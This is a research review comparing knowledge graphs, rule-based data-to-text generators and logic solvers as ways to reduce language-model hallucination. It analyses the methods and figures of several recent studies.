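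Restricting the model's answers doesn't solve the problem either. In *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026), a language model could answer only with entities from the retrieved part of the graph, or abstain. Wrong entities still made up 46% of its responses on WebQSP, 55% on CWQ and 63% on a Polish benchmark. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the retrieved triples include both Canberra and Sydney, the model can still answer Sydney. If retrieval missed Canberra, the only correct response left is to abstain.

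Sawczyn and colleagues then trained a small neural network to judge each proposed entity from the question and the entity's position in the graph. When the system sent suspicious answers back to the model for another try, its F1 score rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points. The network needs labeled right and wrong answers for training, and the researchers trained a separate one for each combination of model and retrieval method. Even so, checking whether an entity fits the question seems more useful than checking whether it is in the graph.

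### Known facts and invented facts

Retrieving a fact may not help a model that already learned it in training. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested this in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, using MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes.

They supplied facts from the graph in two ways. The simpler method retrieved triples about the entities most similar to the question. In the other, a language model linked the names, wrote a query and revised it up to twice if it failed or returned nothing. They then used the second method on a graph of invented drugs and diseases, which no model could have seen in training. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

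| Model | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, similar triples | MedQA, queries | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100 |

No MedQA score changed by more than 3.4 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A pilot with eight questions had shown gains of up to 25 points and losses of up to 12.5, but the full test did not reproduce this pattern. On the invented facts, every model's accuracy rose from roughly chance level on four-option questions to near-perfect.

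Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only if it supplies information the model lacks. The table alone can't prove this, because the two tests differ in more than whether the facts are new to the model. A MedQA question typically describes a patient, so a system may have to make a diagnosis before it can look up the right triple, whereas the researchers wrote the questions about invented facts so that the graph would contain the answers. Their 82% success rate for MedQA queries is only the share that returned something.

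A further test removes much of this difference by putting 24 textbook facts and 80 invented ones in the same graph. The graph raised accuracy on the invented facts from 22–33% to 100%. It had no effect on the textbook facts, but the models already scored 100% on those without it. The experiments are good evidence that supplying facts helps when a model lacks them. They provide little evidence about facts that a model knows imperfectly, which Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge would need another test.

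The researchers build samyama-graph, the graph engine they tested. They have no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the negative result on MedQA. The positive result deserves more caution because it supports using such an engine on a hospital's or company's private data, and they haven't yet tested this on a real private graph.

Models can also sometimes answer questions about new facts correctly. When asked which of several recent drugs treats a given condition, the models chose correctly about 84% of the time for 13 drugs approved in 2026, although most of the models predate the approvals. Drug names follow conventions, so a model can guess that a drug ending in "-penem" is an antibiotic and treats infections. The name pivekimab sunirine gave no such clue to the rare blood cancer it treats, and the models chose it in only one of 12 attempts. Kalai and colleagues draw the same distinction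 between facts that follow a pattern and facts that don't, such as birthdays.

### A large gain on public facts

Canedo's experiments seem to contradict this, because graph facts helped a great deal even though they came from Wikidata, which is public and almost certainly in the models' training text. The 16 experiments included 30,841 trials and used 125 questions and six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For most questions, the prompt contained 50 triples, made up of those needed to reach the answer and other facts about related entities.

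Canedo used two main prompts. The strict one told the model to "answer using only the provided facts", while the looser one let it use its own knowledge as well. F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one, from 0 to 1:

| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Right triples | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Triples from another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
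| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The 0.299 figure comes from a third prompt, which told the model only to answer to the best of its knowledge. The small drop to 0.231 may therefore come from the change of prompt as well as the wrong triples. The effect also varied by model. GPT-5 scored slightly higher with the wrong triples than with none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored close to zero with them.

When models were given no facts, the strict instruction cut the F1 score from 0.299 to 0.035. This large loss of accuracy could still reflect less hallucination, because a model that follows the instruction should decline to answer, which adds nothing to F1. Canedo attributes the score of 0.005 to models declining, but also writes that models don't detect a wrong set of triples. Without a count of abstentions, there is no way to tell how many of the near-zero scores came from hallucinations.

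Canedo was also misled at first, because an early comparison changed the instruction along with the triples. One condition gave the models the right triples and the strict prompt, while the other gave them no triples and a prompt that let them use their own knowledge. On three-hop and four-hop questions, the triples appeared to lower F1 by 0.082 and 0.338. When Canedo used the strict prompt in both conditions, the triples raised F1 by 0.268 and 0.147, although the second figure rests on only 12 questions and wasn't statistically significant.

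Canedo retracted the original finding and thinks other studies may contain the same mistake, but didn't check how many do. Triples may still do harm in some cases. On the four-hop questions, models that could use their own knowledge scored 0.545 without triples and 0.425 with them, though the two prompts again differed.

It is also unclear whether the strict instruction helps or hurts when the triples are correct. The scoring program looked for a line beginning "Answer:", which only the strict prompt required. For the same responses, the instruction either lowered F1 by 0.045 or raised it by 0.039, depending on how the program handled free-form answers.

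Canedo attributes the disagreement with Mandarapu and Kunkunuru to the prompts. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's models could always use what they had learned in training, while the strict prompt in Canedo's main baseline prevented this. The difference in prompts accounts for part of the gap. The triples raised F1 by 0.544 under the strict prompt, but still by 0.328 when the models could use their own knowledge.

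Much of the remaining gain probably comes from public facts that the models couldn't recall. Without triples, the models scored zero on 48 of the 125 questions, whereas even the weakest model answered 71% of MedQA questions correctly. The experiments on training frequency suggest that a fact can be in the training text and still be too rare for a model to learn.

Canedo also made retrieval much easier than it would be in practice, by building each set of triples from the query that defines the correct answer. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's system had to find its own triples. Even with this help, all the correct answers were present for only 92 of the 117 questions where they could have been. (The other eight questions include ones that ask for a count, which no triple states.)

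Adding triples raised F1 from 0.231 to 0.710 on the questions from LC-QuAD, which need one or two hops, but lowered it from 0.427 to 0.270 on those from QALD, which need three or more. This comparison again favours the models without triples, because they could use their own knowledge. But the triples contained all the correct answers for only 16 of QALD's 43 questions, compared with 76 of LC-QuAD's 82. The large average gain therefore comes mainly from simple questions whose answers were in the prompt.

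### How much irrelevant material matters

A retriever can return a few triples, or return many and risk including irrelevant ones. When Canedo kept the triples needed for the answer and replaced all the others with facts about an unrelated question, F1 changed by only 0.003. Increasing the number of triples from 50 to 200 made no measurable difference either. Canedo recommends that developers focus on finding the necessary facts rather than removing unnecessary ones.

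Jwa and colleagues tested seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On WebQSP and two sets of simpler questions, these models gave exactly correct answers more often from a compact selection of facts than from a longer list ranked by relevance. The compact selection used about a tenth to a third as many tokens. On CWQ, the open models did equally well with both, while stronger models did better with the longer list.

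These results may not conflict. Canedo guaranteed that the prompt contained the necessary triples, but a list ranked by relevance may omit one. The compact selection may have helped because it was more complete rather than because it was shorter. The models also differed, and a small open model may be more easily distracted by irrelevant facts.

### Hallucination rates in clinical studies

Some reported improvements are much larger. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) cites a study of clinical questions in which using a knowledge graph with an ontology reduced hallucination from 63% to 1.7%. Tuan and Sanyal report that the system's accuracy was 98%, compared with 37% for ChatGPT-4. The study they cite is *Ontology-grounded knowledge graphs for mitigating hallucinations in large language models* (Taha, Morsey and Ali, 2026), published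 in the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics*.

These figures are weak evidence about ontologies in general. The baseline accuracy and hallucination rate add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that every answer not marked correct, including any abstention, counted as a hallucination. ChatGPT-4 is also several generations old. Most importantly, Tuan and Sanyal describe a comparison between a system with a medical graph and a chatbot, so the improvement could come from having the medical facts in any form. Their summary also omits the number of questions and who judged the answers.

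Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published between January 2019 and April 2025. Twelve of them used knowledge graphs, with reported reductions in hallucination of 25% to 45%. The range was 30% to 50% in 18 studies of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which usually means putting retrieved text in the prompt. Graphs helped more with questions about facts than with questions that needed reasoning.

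These results don't show that text works slightly better than graphs, because the studies used different models, questions and definitions of hallucination. For that reason, Basu and Huynh didn't combine the results statistically. They rated only 11 of the 44 studies as high quality. Seven were themselves systematic reviews, so some results may count more than once. Most studies gave no standardized measurements.

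The review's own figures also need careful reading. For systems in which a human expert checks the output, one passage gives 85% to 95% as the accuracy, while a table gives the same range as the reduction in hallucination. These are different quantities, since raising accuracy from 80% to 90%, for instance, cuts errors by 50%. The ranges suggest that both graphs and text can help, but they aren't precise enough to rank the two.

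### Graphs compared with plain text

Few studies compare a graph with plain text containing the same facts. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru did so for 40 invented facts, each described in a short document. In one condition, they put the relevant passage in the prompt. In the other, a language model extracted the fact from the document and added it to a graph, and the system answered from the graph. Both conditions scored 100% on 80 questions, while the model alone scored 20%.

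The text method needed a language model for all 80 answers, but the graph method needed one only 40 times, once to extract each fact. A program could then answer further questions about the same fact without the model. The graph method therefore reduces model use only when people ask about a fact more than once. A mistake in the extraction would remain in the graph and affect every later answer about that fact.

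As with AMR, formal notation didn't help the model read the facts when Canedo tested the same triples in seven formats. Plain sentences, a table and three formal notations all scored between 0.580 and 0.589. Two other formal notations scored about 0.50, apparently because they replaced the names of relations with codes, so the model had to know or guess that `P166` means "award received". Plain sentences needed 644 tokens for 50 triples, compared with 2,383 for the longest notation.

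An ontology may help a system find the right facts. *OG-RAG*, by Sharma, Kumar and Li, uses one to organize the material a system retrieves for specialized fields such as healthcare, law and agriculture. According to Tuan and Sanyal, this increased the recall of relevant facts by 55% and the correctness of answers by 40% across four models, compared with ordinary text retrieval. If those figures are right, the benefit comes from choosing better material, which is consistent with Canedo's finding that the format hardly matters once the right facts are in the prompt.

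Ontologies probably help more with subjects that a model's training data covers thinly. Tuan and Sanyal ran 1,800 trials with three models in five industries, adding an ontology's definitions of business terms and roles to some of the prompts. The definitions made the models' use of business metrics more accurate and kept their answers more consistent with the assigned role. The gain was about twice as large for the two Vietnamese industries as for the English-language ones, presumably because the models' training data contained less about them. The tests used a platform that Tuan is affiliated with, and neither measure counts hallucinations directly.

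Graphs can help small models more than large ones, as one would expect, since small models have generally learned fewer facts. In some tests on medical questions, models of a few billion parameters gained a lot, while models already near the maximum score hardly improved. But on MedQA, the graph changed GPT-4.1 nano's score by only −2.0 or +1.4 points, even though nano had the most room to improve of the four models. On the invented facts, all four models improved by similar amounts because none of them had learned any of the answers.

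A program can answer questions from a graph without a language model, which is the graph's clearest advantage over text. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested a simple program that ran a prepared query and matched the result to one of the answer options. It correctly answered every textbook question and every question about invented facts, equalling the best score of any language model with the graph. The language model therefore added no accuracy on these predictable questions. The researchers had written the query in advance for that type of question, so the program never had to interpret unfamiliar wording.

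## Generating text by rules from a formal record

The program that answered Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's questions without a language model only had to pick one of the listed options. Other programs turn triples into whole sentences, a task called data-to-text generation. Researchers can use this task to compare a language model directly with explicit rules, by giving both the same triples and counting the facts each adds or leaves out. Neural generators now get most of the attention, but Reiter (2025) argues in *Natural Language Generation* that rules are still the best way to build some applications.

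### Two triples through a rule-based generator

Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, give this example of an input:

```
(Mozart, birthplace, Vienna)
(Mozart, birth year, 1756)
```

A rule-based generator could process it as follows:

1. It chooses which facts to report. A database may hold hundreds of facts about Mozart, and a rule for short biographies might select only these two.
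2. It puts the facts in order. Here, a rule places the year before the place.
3. It fills in a pattern for each relation. Both relations can use "[subject] was born in [object]", which gives "Mozart was born in 1756" and "Mozart was born in Vienna".
4. It joins the sentences. They share a subject and a verb, so another rule merges them into "Mozart was born in 1756 in Vienna."

In most experiments, the researchers have already chosen the facts, so the generator starts at the second step.

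The names and dates come directly from the triples, so unsupported content can enter only through a pattern's fixed words or a faulty rule. A developer can check both before anyone uses the system. But the generator can't correct errors in its data. Mozart was born in Salzburg, so this sentence is false even though it matches the record.

### How a neural generator adds or drops a fact

A language model receives the same triples as a line of text and writes its output one token at a time. Nothing in this procedure ties each word to a triple. After "Mozart", the words "the Austrian composer" are quite likely, but they would add two facts that the triples don't contain. After "Mozart was born in 1756", a full stop is likely, but it would leave out the birthplace. The model might also write "Salzburg", which would make the sentence true but unfaithful to the triples.

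Errors like these still occur. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues gave nine open models triples about Czech and Slovak subjects, some of them deliberately false. One triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, despite an instruction to keep every date exactly as given. Qwen3.5 122B gave the date when builders laid the foundation stone of the National Theatre in Prague but did not name the theatre. Tiny Aya, a small model, wrote that Slovenia has 15 ministries when the triple was about Slovakia.

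### Rules copied from human sentences

Writing rules by hand is slow, so Warczyński and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write them. They used WebNLG, a benchmark that pairs small sets of triples with sentences written by people. For each training example that the existing rules didn't cover, the model received the triples and the human sentence and wrote a short piece of Python code to produce that sentence. A program ran the code and accepted it if the output was within about five characters of the human sentence. Otherwise, the model could correct the code twice and, if both corrections failed, start over once.

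This produced 3,408 rules in less than seven hours. The finished generator runs without a language model. It looks for a rule that covers exactly the combination of relations in the input triples. If it finds none, it splits the input into groups, starting with the largest group that has a rule. If a relation has no rule, the generator outputs the bare triple, such as "Mozart birthplace Vienna".

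To cover more combinations, the researchers also had the model invent examples for every set of two, three or four relations that were likely to occur together. The number of such sets grows quickly. A group of 20 relations has

$$\binom{20}{2} + \binom{20}{3} + \binom{20}{4} = 190 + 1140 + 4845 = 6175.$$

This step added about 110,000 rules but hardly changed the scores.

The researchers compared the rules with two neural generators, BART and Llama 3 70B itself. They trained BART, an older and much smaller model, further on WebNLG's human sentences, and prompted Llama to describe the triples directly. BLEU measures how many word sequences an output shares with human versions, while BLEURT is trained to imitate human ratings. Experts also checked the outputs for 75 sets of triples without knowing which system had written each one. They counted unsupported facts as major hallucinations and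 slips such as misspelled names as minor ones.

| Measure | Trained BART | Prompted Llama 3 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 53.3 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| BLEURT | 0.257 | 0.113 | 0.157 |
| Major hallucinations | 33% | 7% | 13% |
| Minor hallucinations | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Omissions | 19% | 7% | 8% |

BART came closest to the wording of the human sentences but hallucinated most. BLEU can miss such errors because changing "1756" to "1765" in the Mozart sentence alters only one of its seven words.

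The rules produced significantly fewer major hallucinations than BART, but about twice as many as the model that wrote the rules. The second difference could be due to chance, since it is only about ten outputs against five. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the idea that rules hallucinate less than a large language model.

One of the published rules can produce hallucinations. It covers people with a birth date, a birthplace, a university and an award, and its last sentence is "He won the prestigious {award}." Nothing in the four relations indicates that the award is prestigious or that the winner is a man. The model presumably copied both details from one person's biography, and the rule would apply them to everyone with the same four relations. Warczyński and colleagues also suspect that some of the invented examples contained hallucinations, which the rules then reproduced.

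A programmer can correct such a rule permanently. In a small test, an experienced programmer fixed five hallucinated outputs in an average of three minutes each, without lowering the automatic scores. Warczyński and colleagues take this as evidence that the system is interpretable. A typical rule is only five lines long, but nobody could read all 113,000 of them in advance. The programmer also started from errors that human annotators had already found. Correcting one rule doesn't correct the same mistake in another.

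### A generator written from scratch

Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, tried to avoid both the human sentences and the huge number of rules. Their method uses several agents, which are language models with different instructions:

1. A test engineer invents sets of triples until at least three tests cover each relation in the graph.
2. An architect designs the program, and a software engineer writes it one function at a time.
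3. An evaluator runs the program on the tests and asks Llama 3.3 whether each output states all the facts and nothing else.
4. An analyst studies the failures and sends the work back, either to the engineer to rewrite some functions or to the architect for a new design.

The cycle ends when the program passes every test or reaches a limit of 25 rounds (10 when the agents run on GPT-4.1). The process produced 16 programs for WebNLG, one for each subject area. The programs average 168 lines because they don't need a rule for every combination of relations. A typical program groups the triples by subject, turns each group into a clause and refines the clause into a sentence.

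Lango and Dušek used five test sets. Besides WebNLG, they took three from the 2024 GEM competition: one with true facts, one with swapped names that make the facts false, and one about fictional things. The fifth, OpenDialKG, consists of lines of dialogue with matching triples. The baselines were again a trained BART and a prompted Llama, this time version 3.3. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of outputs that added a fact and the second is the percentage that omitted one, as judged by Llama 3.3:

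| Test set | Trained BART | Prompted Llama 3.3 | Rules by GPT-4.1 | Rules by Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 51.0 / 52.6 | 4.4 / 8.0 | 2.9 / 11.1 | 1.9 / 6.5 |
| GEM, true | 52.7 / 51.2 | 2.7 / 7.6 | 3.4 / 10.8 | 2.1 / 6.6 |
| GEM, false | 61.3 / 62.2 | 20.9 / 8.0 | 6.9 / 12.8 | 5.4 / 9.1 |
| GEM, fictional | 58.0 / 59.9 | 1.8 / 9.6 | 3.6 / 9.8 | 3.0 / 9.8 |
| OpenDialKG | 5.2 / 13.9 | 3.0 / 6.3 | 1.3 / 2.2 | 3.3 / 14.6 |

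The rules clearly beat BART on WebNLG and GEM, but their advantage over the prompted model is less consistent. It is largest on the false facts, which a model may correct but a rule can't. On the fictional facts, the prompted model added less than either set of rules. The rules written by GPT-4.1 also omitted more facts than the prompted model on all four WebNLG and GEM sets.

Llama 3.3 was a questionable judge for this comparison because it was rating its own output against programs that the agents had revised until they passed its review. The first bias could favor its own output, while the second could favor the programs.

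Human annotators provide better evidence. Six experts checked 100 WebNLG examples and found no hallucinations at all in the output of the rules written by GPT-4.1:

| System | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Omissions | Awkward or ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained BART | 40% | 22% | 25% | 20% |
| Prompted Llama 3.3 | 5% | 7% | 6% | 22% |
| Rules by GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% |

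The true rate may be above zero even though the sample of 100 contained no hallucinations. If the rate were 3%, about one such sample in 20 would contain none, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. Llama's five major hallucinations are also too few to establish a difference on their own, although the minor ones differ in the same direction.

The prompt may explain part of the gap. It contained a request for "a plain text description of this data" but no instruction to avoid adding facts. The evaluator, by contrast, rejected any program whose output added information. A fairer baseline would have given Llama the same requirement, and perhaps a second model to check its sentences.

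The rules did better on wording than in the earlier study. On WebNLG, BART again had the highest BLEU score, at 43.5, compared with 39.3 for the rules written by GPT-4.1 and 36.2 for Llama. But the GPT-4.1 rules had the highest BLEURT score, at 0.184, compared with 0.128 for BART.

The clearest advantage of the rule-based programs is speed. They processed the whole WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor. BART took 249 seconds on a graphics processor and Llama took 6,360. These times exclude the work of writing the programs, which takes many calls to a language model but happens only once.

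### Finding the line that produced a word

Lango and Dušek tested their claim of interpretability on two professional programmers, one with two years of experience and one with more than ten. After studying the code, the programmers saw 25 outputs, each with one word highlighted at random, and had to identify the line of code that produced it. The researchers checked each answer by deleting the line and running the program again. Both programmers identified the correct line every time, taking 9.6 seconds on average.

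They also had to repair every output in which the human annotators had found an omission, and they did so without AI assistance, almost always in under five minutes. They described the code as fully understandable, though untidy in places and with some unused parts.

This is a better test than asking a judge whether an explanation sounds right, as in the evaluation of Distributional Semantics Tracing, because deleting a line changes the program. It is still fairly easy to pass, because deleting a line that assembles the whole sentence would also remove the highlighted word. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the programmer found the exact cause. The test also involved only two people, both of whom could read Python. A reader who doesn't program would need someone to explain the code.

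### Whether current models still add facts

BART is a weak model by 2026 standards. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemma 4, Granite 4.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra on the WebNLG benchmark, with three worked examples in each prompt. They compared these models with T5-large, another older model, which they trained on the benchmark. They didn't include a rule-based system.

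One of the researchers checked the short texts that Nemotron and T5 generated from the same 110 sets of triples, and a second reviewed the disputed cases. Nemotron, a very large current model, added unsupported material in nine texts (about 8%), even though its prompt forbade explanations and commentary. It omitted a triple in one. T5 was unfaithful in 14 texts, mostly because it altered names or relations, and omitted at least one triple in 11.

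Many such additions are subtle. Across the full test set, the models turned the relation "club" into "plays for", "largest city" into "county seat" and "language" into "official language". A rule that expressed "club" as "plays for" would make the same mistake, so the 8% isn't directly comparable with the zero that Lango and Dušek's annotators reported. To compare them, the same people would have to judge both kinds of output by the same standard.

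Automatic judges often miss these additions. The two language models that Priyanka and colleagues used as judges flagged only one of the 12 additions that people found in the outputs of Nemotron and T5. They were much better at detecting altered names, reversed relations and omissions. The automatic counts for OpenDialKG and GEM, which Lango and Dušek did not check by hand, may therefore be too low.

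Kochelka and colleagues also found that the measured effect of false input depends on the judge. With Kimi K3 as the judge, false input lowered the models' average faithfulness by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed less well with human ratings, the drop was 0.18 on the same outputs. Llama 3.3 judged its own descriptions of false facts and found additions in 20.9% of them, so part of that figure may also reflect the judge. The largest models in Kochelka and colleagues' test scored 4.94 on true facts and 4.92 on false ones, which suggests that current models seldom correct their input when told not to.

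Language models can also win such comparisons. Jobanputra and Demberg (2025) report that their system ranked first in the GEM competition's human evaluation for avoiding additions and for avoiding omissions. The system uses a language model to write the text and a symbolic program to retrieve examples for the prompt.

### From short descriptions to conversation

All these tests are easy in that their inputs are small. Reiter (2023), in *LLMs and Data-to-text*, classifies WebNLG as simple data-to-text, in which a small input clearly defines the meaning of a one- or two-sentence output. Errors increase with the size of the input. According to the stricter of Priyanka and colleagues' two judges, GPT-5 mini was unfaithful in 3.7% of descriptions of one triple and 11.3% of descriptions of five. The rate for T5 rose from 4.6% to 30.9%. The benchmark stops at seven triples, so it can't be used to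 measure how often a model would add facts in a report based on hundreds.

Rules should handle large inputs of a familiar kind better, since adding triples doesn't change the patterns, but they break easily on unfamiliar inputs. The programs that agents wrote ran without errors on WebNLG but failed on some GEM examples because the dates had a different format. They can describe a new person or city, but only using relations that were in the graph when the agents wrote the code. They also produce the same wording every time unless somebody writes alternatives, and each alternative is another pattern to check.

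These limits are much more serious in conversation. OpenDialKG comes from dialogues, but the systems didn't use the earlier turns and received the facts for each line in advance. A real user might ask why Mozart left Salzburg, or whether a beginner could play one of his sonatas. A generator can't answer if the record lacks the reasons or the level of difficulty. Its patterns also can't interpret the question, so another component must work out what the user wants and find the relevant triples.

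That step can go wrong before any rule applies. Canedo's triples for the question about Alexander Pope's burial place were about the racing driver Jenson Button, so a rule-based generator would have accurately described Button instead of answering the question.

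## Translating text into logic and checking it with a solver

A solver can check a statement that a language model has already written, so a system can keep the model's flexible wording and still test the result against a record. Both the record and the statement have to be in logic first. Usually a language model does the translation, and the procedure has three steps:

1. The model formalizes the premises, which are the facts and rules the system trusts, and the claim to be checked.
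2. The solver tests whether the claim follows from the premises, contradicts them or does neither.
3. The model reports the verdict in ordinary language.

Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, introduced this design. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes Logic-LM as translating a problem into symbols, running a solver and interpreting the result. In LINC, a language model translates premises and conclusions into first-order logic, and a theorem prover performs the inference.

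In the second step, the solver looks for an interpretation that makes all the premises true and the claim false. If none exists, the claim follows from the premises. The solver then looks for an interpretation that makes the premises and the claim all true. If none exists, the claim contradicts the premises. If it finds both kinds of interpretation, the answer is "unknown".

The solver's verdict about the formulas is reliable, but the model may still misreport it in the final answer. The translation into formulas can also be wrong, and most of the research concerns that problem.

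### One return rule, three formalizations

Suppose a shop has this rule: "Members may return items within 30 days unless they were on sale." A member bought a lamp on sale ten days ago and asks a chatbot whether she can return it.

Let $\text{recent}(x)$ mean that a member bought $x$ within the last 30 days. A literal translation of the rule is

$$\forall x\,\big((\text{recent}(x) \land \neg\text{sale}(x)) \rightarrow \text{returnable}(x)\big).$$

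The facts are $\text{recent}(\text{lamp})$ and $\text{sale}(\text{lamp})$. The rule covers only items that were not on sale, so it has no consequences for the lamp. The premises are true in an interpretation where she can return it and also in one where she can't, so the solver outputs "unknown".

Most customers would understand the rule as forbidding the return. To capture that reading, the translator has to add a second formula:

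$$\forall x\,\big(\text{sale}(x) \rightarrow \neg\text{returnable}(x)\big).$$

Now the solver returns "no". Both answers follow correctly from the formulas it was given. If the chatbot had told the customer that she couldn't return the lamp, a checking program would have marked the reply as unsupported under the first formalization and correct under the second.

Another option is a logic with defaults, in which a rule applies unless something blocks it:

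```
returnable(X) :- recent(X), not on_sale(X).
```

Here `:-` means "if", and `not` means that the program can't show the item was on sale. Programs of this kind usually make the closed-world assumption. The three versions also differ when the shop has no record of whether the lamp was on sale:

| Formalization | Lamp was on sale | No record of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Literal conditional | unknown | unknown |
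| Conditional with prohibition | no | unknown |
| Default rule | no | yes |

The default rule gives the most useful answers, but its "yes" would be false if an employee had forgotten to record the sale.

### Airline fees, taxes and basketball trades

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) tested a logic with defaults on real policies. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy into a program once and listed the facts the program would need. For each question, another model extracted those facts without access to the policy, and a solver computed the answer.

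The policies covered airline baggage fees, income tax, salary rules for basketball trades in the NBA, and workplace conduct. The baseline was the same model answering from the policy text, with or without a worked example. Each cell gives the better baseline's accuracy, then the accuracy with the solver:

| Model | Airline | Tax | NBA | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38% → 100% | 10% → 31% | 25% → 48% | 95% → 96% |
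| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% → 97% | 3% → 31% | 32% → 49% | 96% → 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7% → 94% | 7% → 31% | 39% → 50% | 96% → 94% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1% → 61% | 0% → 31% | 32% → 36% | 96% → 93% |

The solver helped with the first three policies, which require arithmetic and combine many conditions, but it made little difference to the workplace policy. A rule such as "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol" needs no chain of inference. The only difficulty is recognizing whether a described situation breaks it, and the extracting model has to do that with or without a solver.

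The tax results suggest an error in the formalization. Four models of very different sizes all reached exactly 31%, so the limit probably lies in the program they shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their programs. Such a gap affects every customer whose case falls into it, but it needs to be corrected only once.

Opus may account for part of the improvement, because it is a stronger model than the four in the table. A fairer baseline would have included Opus answering the questions directly. Still, the solver made answers more stable. When the researchers reworded the airline questions or added distracting material, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 38% to 27% without the solver and from 100% to 98% with it.

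Translating the policies also exposed an ambiguity in one of them. For 94 of the 300 airline questions, the program allowed two or three answers, for example because a passenger had several bags and the policy didn't specify which one was free. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the lowest fee. A language model answering from the text would also have had to choose, possibly without anyone noticing.

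### Translating the formula back into English

One way to detect a bad formula is to have a model translate it back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. *VeriTrans* (Liu, Kodakandla and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,100 problems from the SatBench benchmark. Each problem lists conditions in English, and the system has to decide whether they can all be true together. GPT-4o mini wrote the formulas, and a program scored how much of the original wording reappeared in the English translated back from them.

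The solver's verdict was correct for 94.46% of all the problems. Keeping only the 68% of translations with a similarity score of at least 75 out of 100 did not visibly improve accuracy, which stayed at about 94%.

A score based on shared words hardly changes when "and" becomes "or". A more careful comparison could still miss errors that the model makes both when translating into logic and when translating back. If the model misreads "unless" when writing the formula, it may turn the faulty formula back into a sentence with "unless".

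A correct verdict doesn't prove that the formula is correct either. The VeriTrans system was right on 99.81% of solvable problems, meaning those whose conditions could all be true at once, and 89.13% of unsolvable ones. A model that sometimes lost a condition would produce this pattern. Removing a condition can never make a solvable problem unsolvable, so the verdict on a solvable problem would be right even though the formula was wrong.

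### Checking the formula against a grammar

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a program, rather than a language model, to judge the translation. The program derives its own formulas from the sentence and checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them.

It starts with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar produces a structure that leaves some ambiguities open, and a second program lists the possible ways of resolving them. For "Every student saw a teacher", there are two:

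$$\forall x\,\big(\text{student}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{teacher}(y) \land \text{saw}(x,y))\big)$$

$$\exists y\,\big(\text{teacher}(y) \land \forall x\,(\text{student}(x) \rightarrow \text{saw}(x,y))\big)$$

In the first, the students may have seen different teachers, while in the second they all saw the same one. A fixed set of rules converts each reading into a formula like these. If the rules don't cover a construction, the program marks that reading as unsupported instead of outputting a formula that may be wrong.

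FOL-Proof then compares the model's formula $\phi$ with each reading $\psi$. After matching trivial differences in names, such as "saw" and "see", it asks a solver whether

$$\neg(\phi \leftrightarrow \psi)$$

can be true. If it can't, the two formulas agree in every possible situation. The program returns one of four verdicts:

- **Certified:** the formula is equivalent to at least one reading.
- **Not derivable:** the program completed its search, and the formula matches none of the supported readings.
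- **Abstain:** the program couldn't finish the search, or the sentence contains something it doesn't support.
- **Invalid candidate:** the formula is malformed, for example because it has a variable that no quantifier covers.

If a model translates the sentence about the teacher as $\forall x\,(\text{student}(x) \land \dots)$, using "and" where the first reading has an arrow, the formula implies that everything is a student. It matches neither reading, so the verdict is "not derivable".

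Clark and Katz had three small models, the largest with about seven billion parameters, translate sentences from four benchmarks. They compared FOL-Proof's verdicts with the benchmarks' own formulas:

| Benchmark | Formulas checked | Wrong but certified | Right but rejected | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFaithCheck | 3,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| PrOntoQA | 12,682 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| RuleTaker | about 14,000 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
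| ProofWriter | 7,666 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the wrong formulas were malformed, so a simple syntax check would have caught them. FOL-Proof certified about 1% of the well-formed wrong formulas on LongFaithCheck and 1.5% on PrOntoQA. Three language models did much worse as judges. In a separate test on LongFaithCheck, the best one accepted 98.8% of correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of those with a deliberate error. A stronger model might judge better, but Clark and Katz didn't test one.

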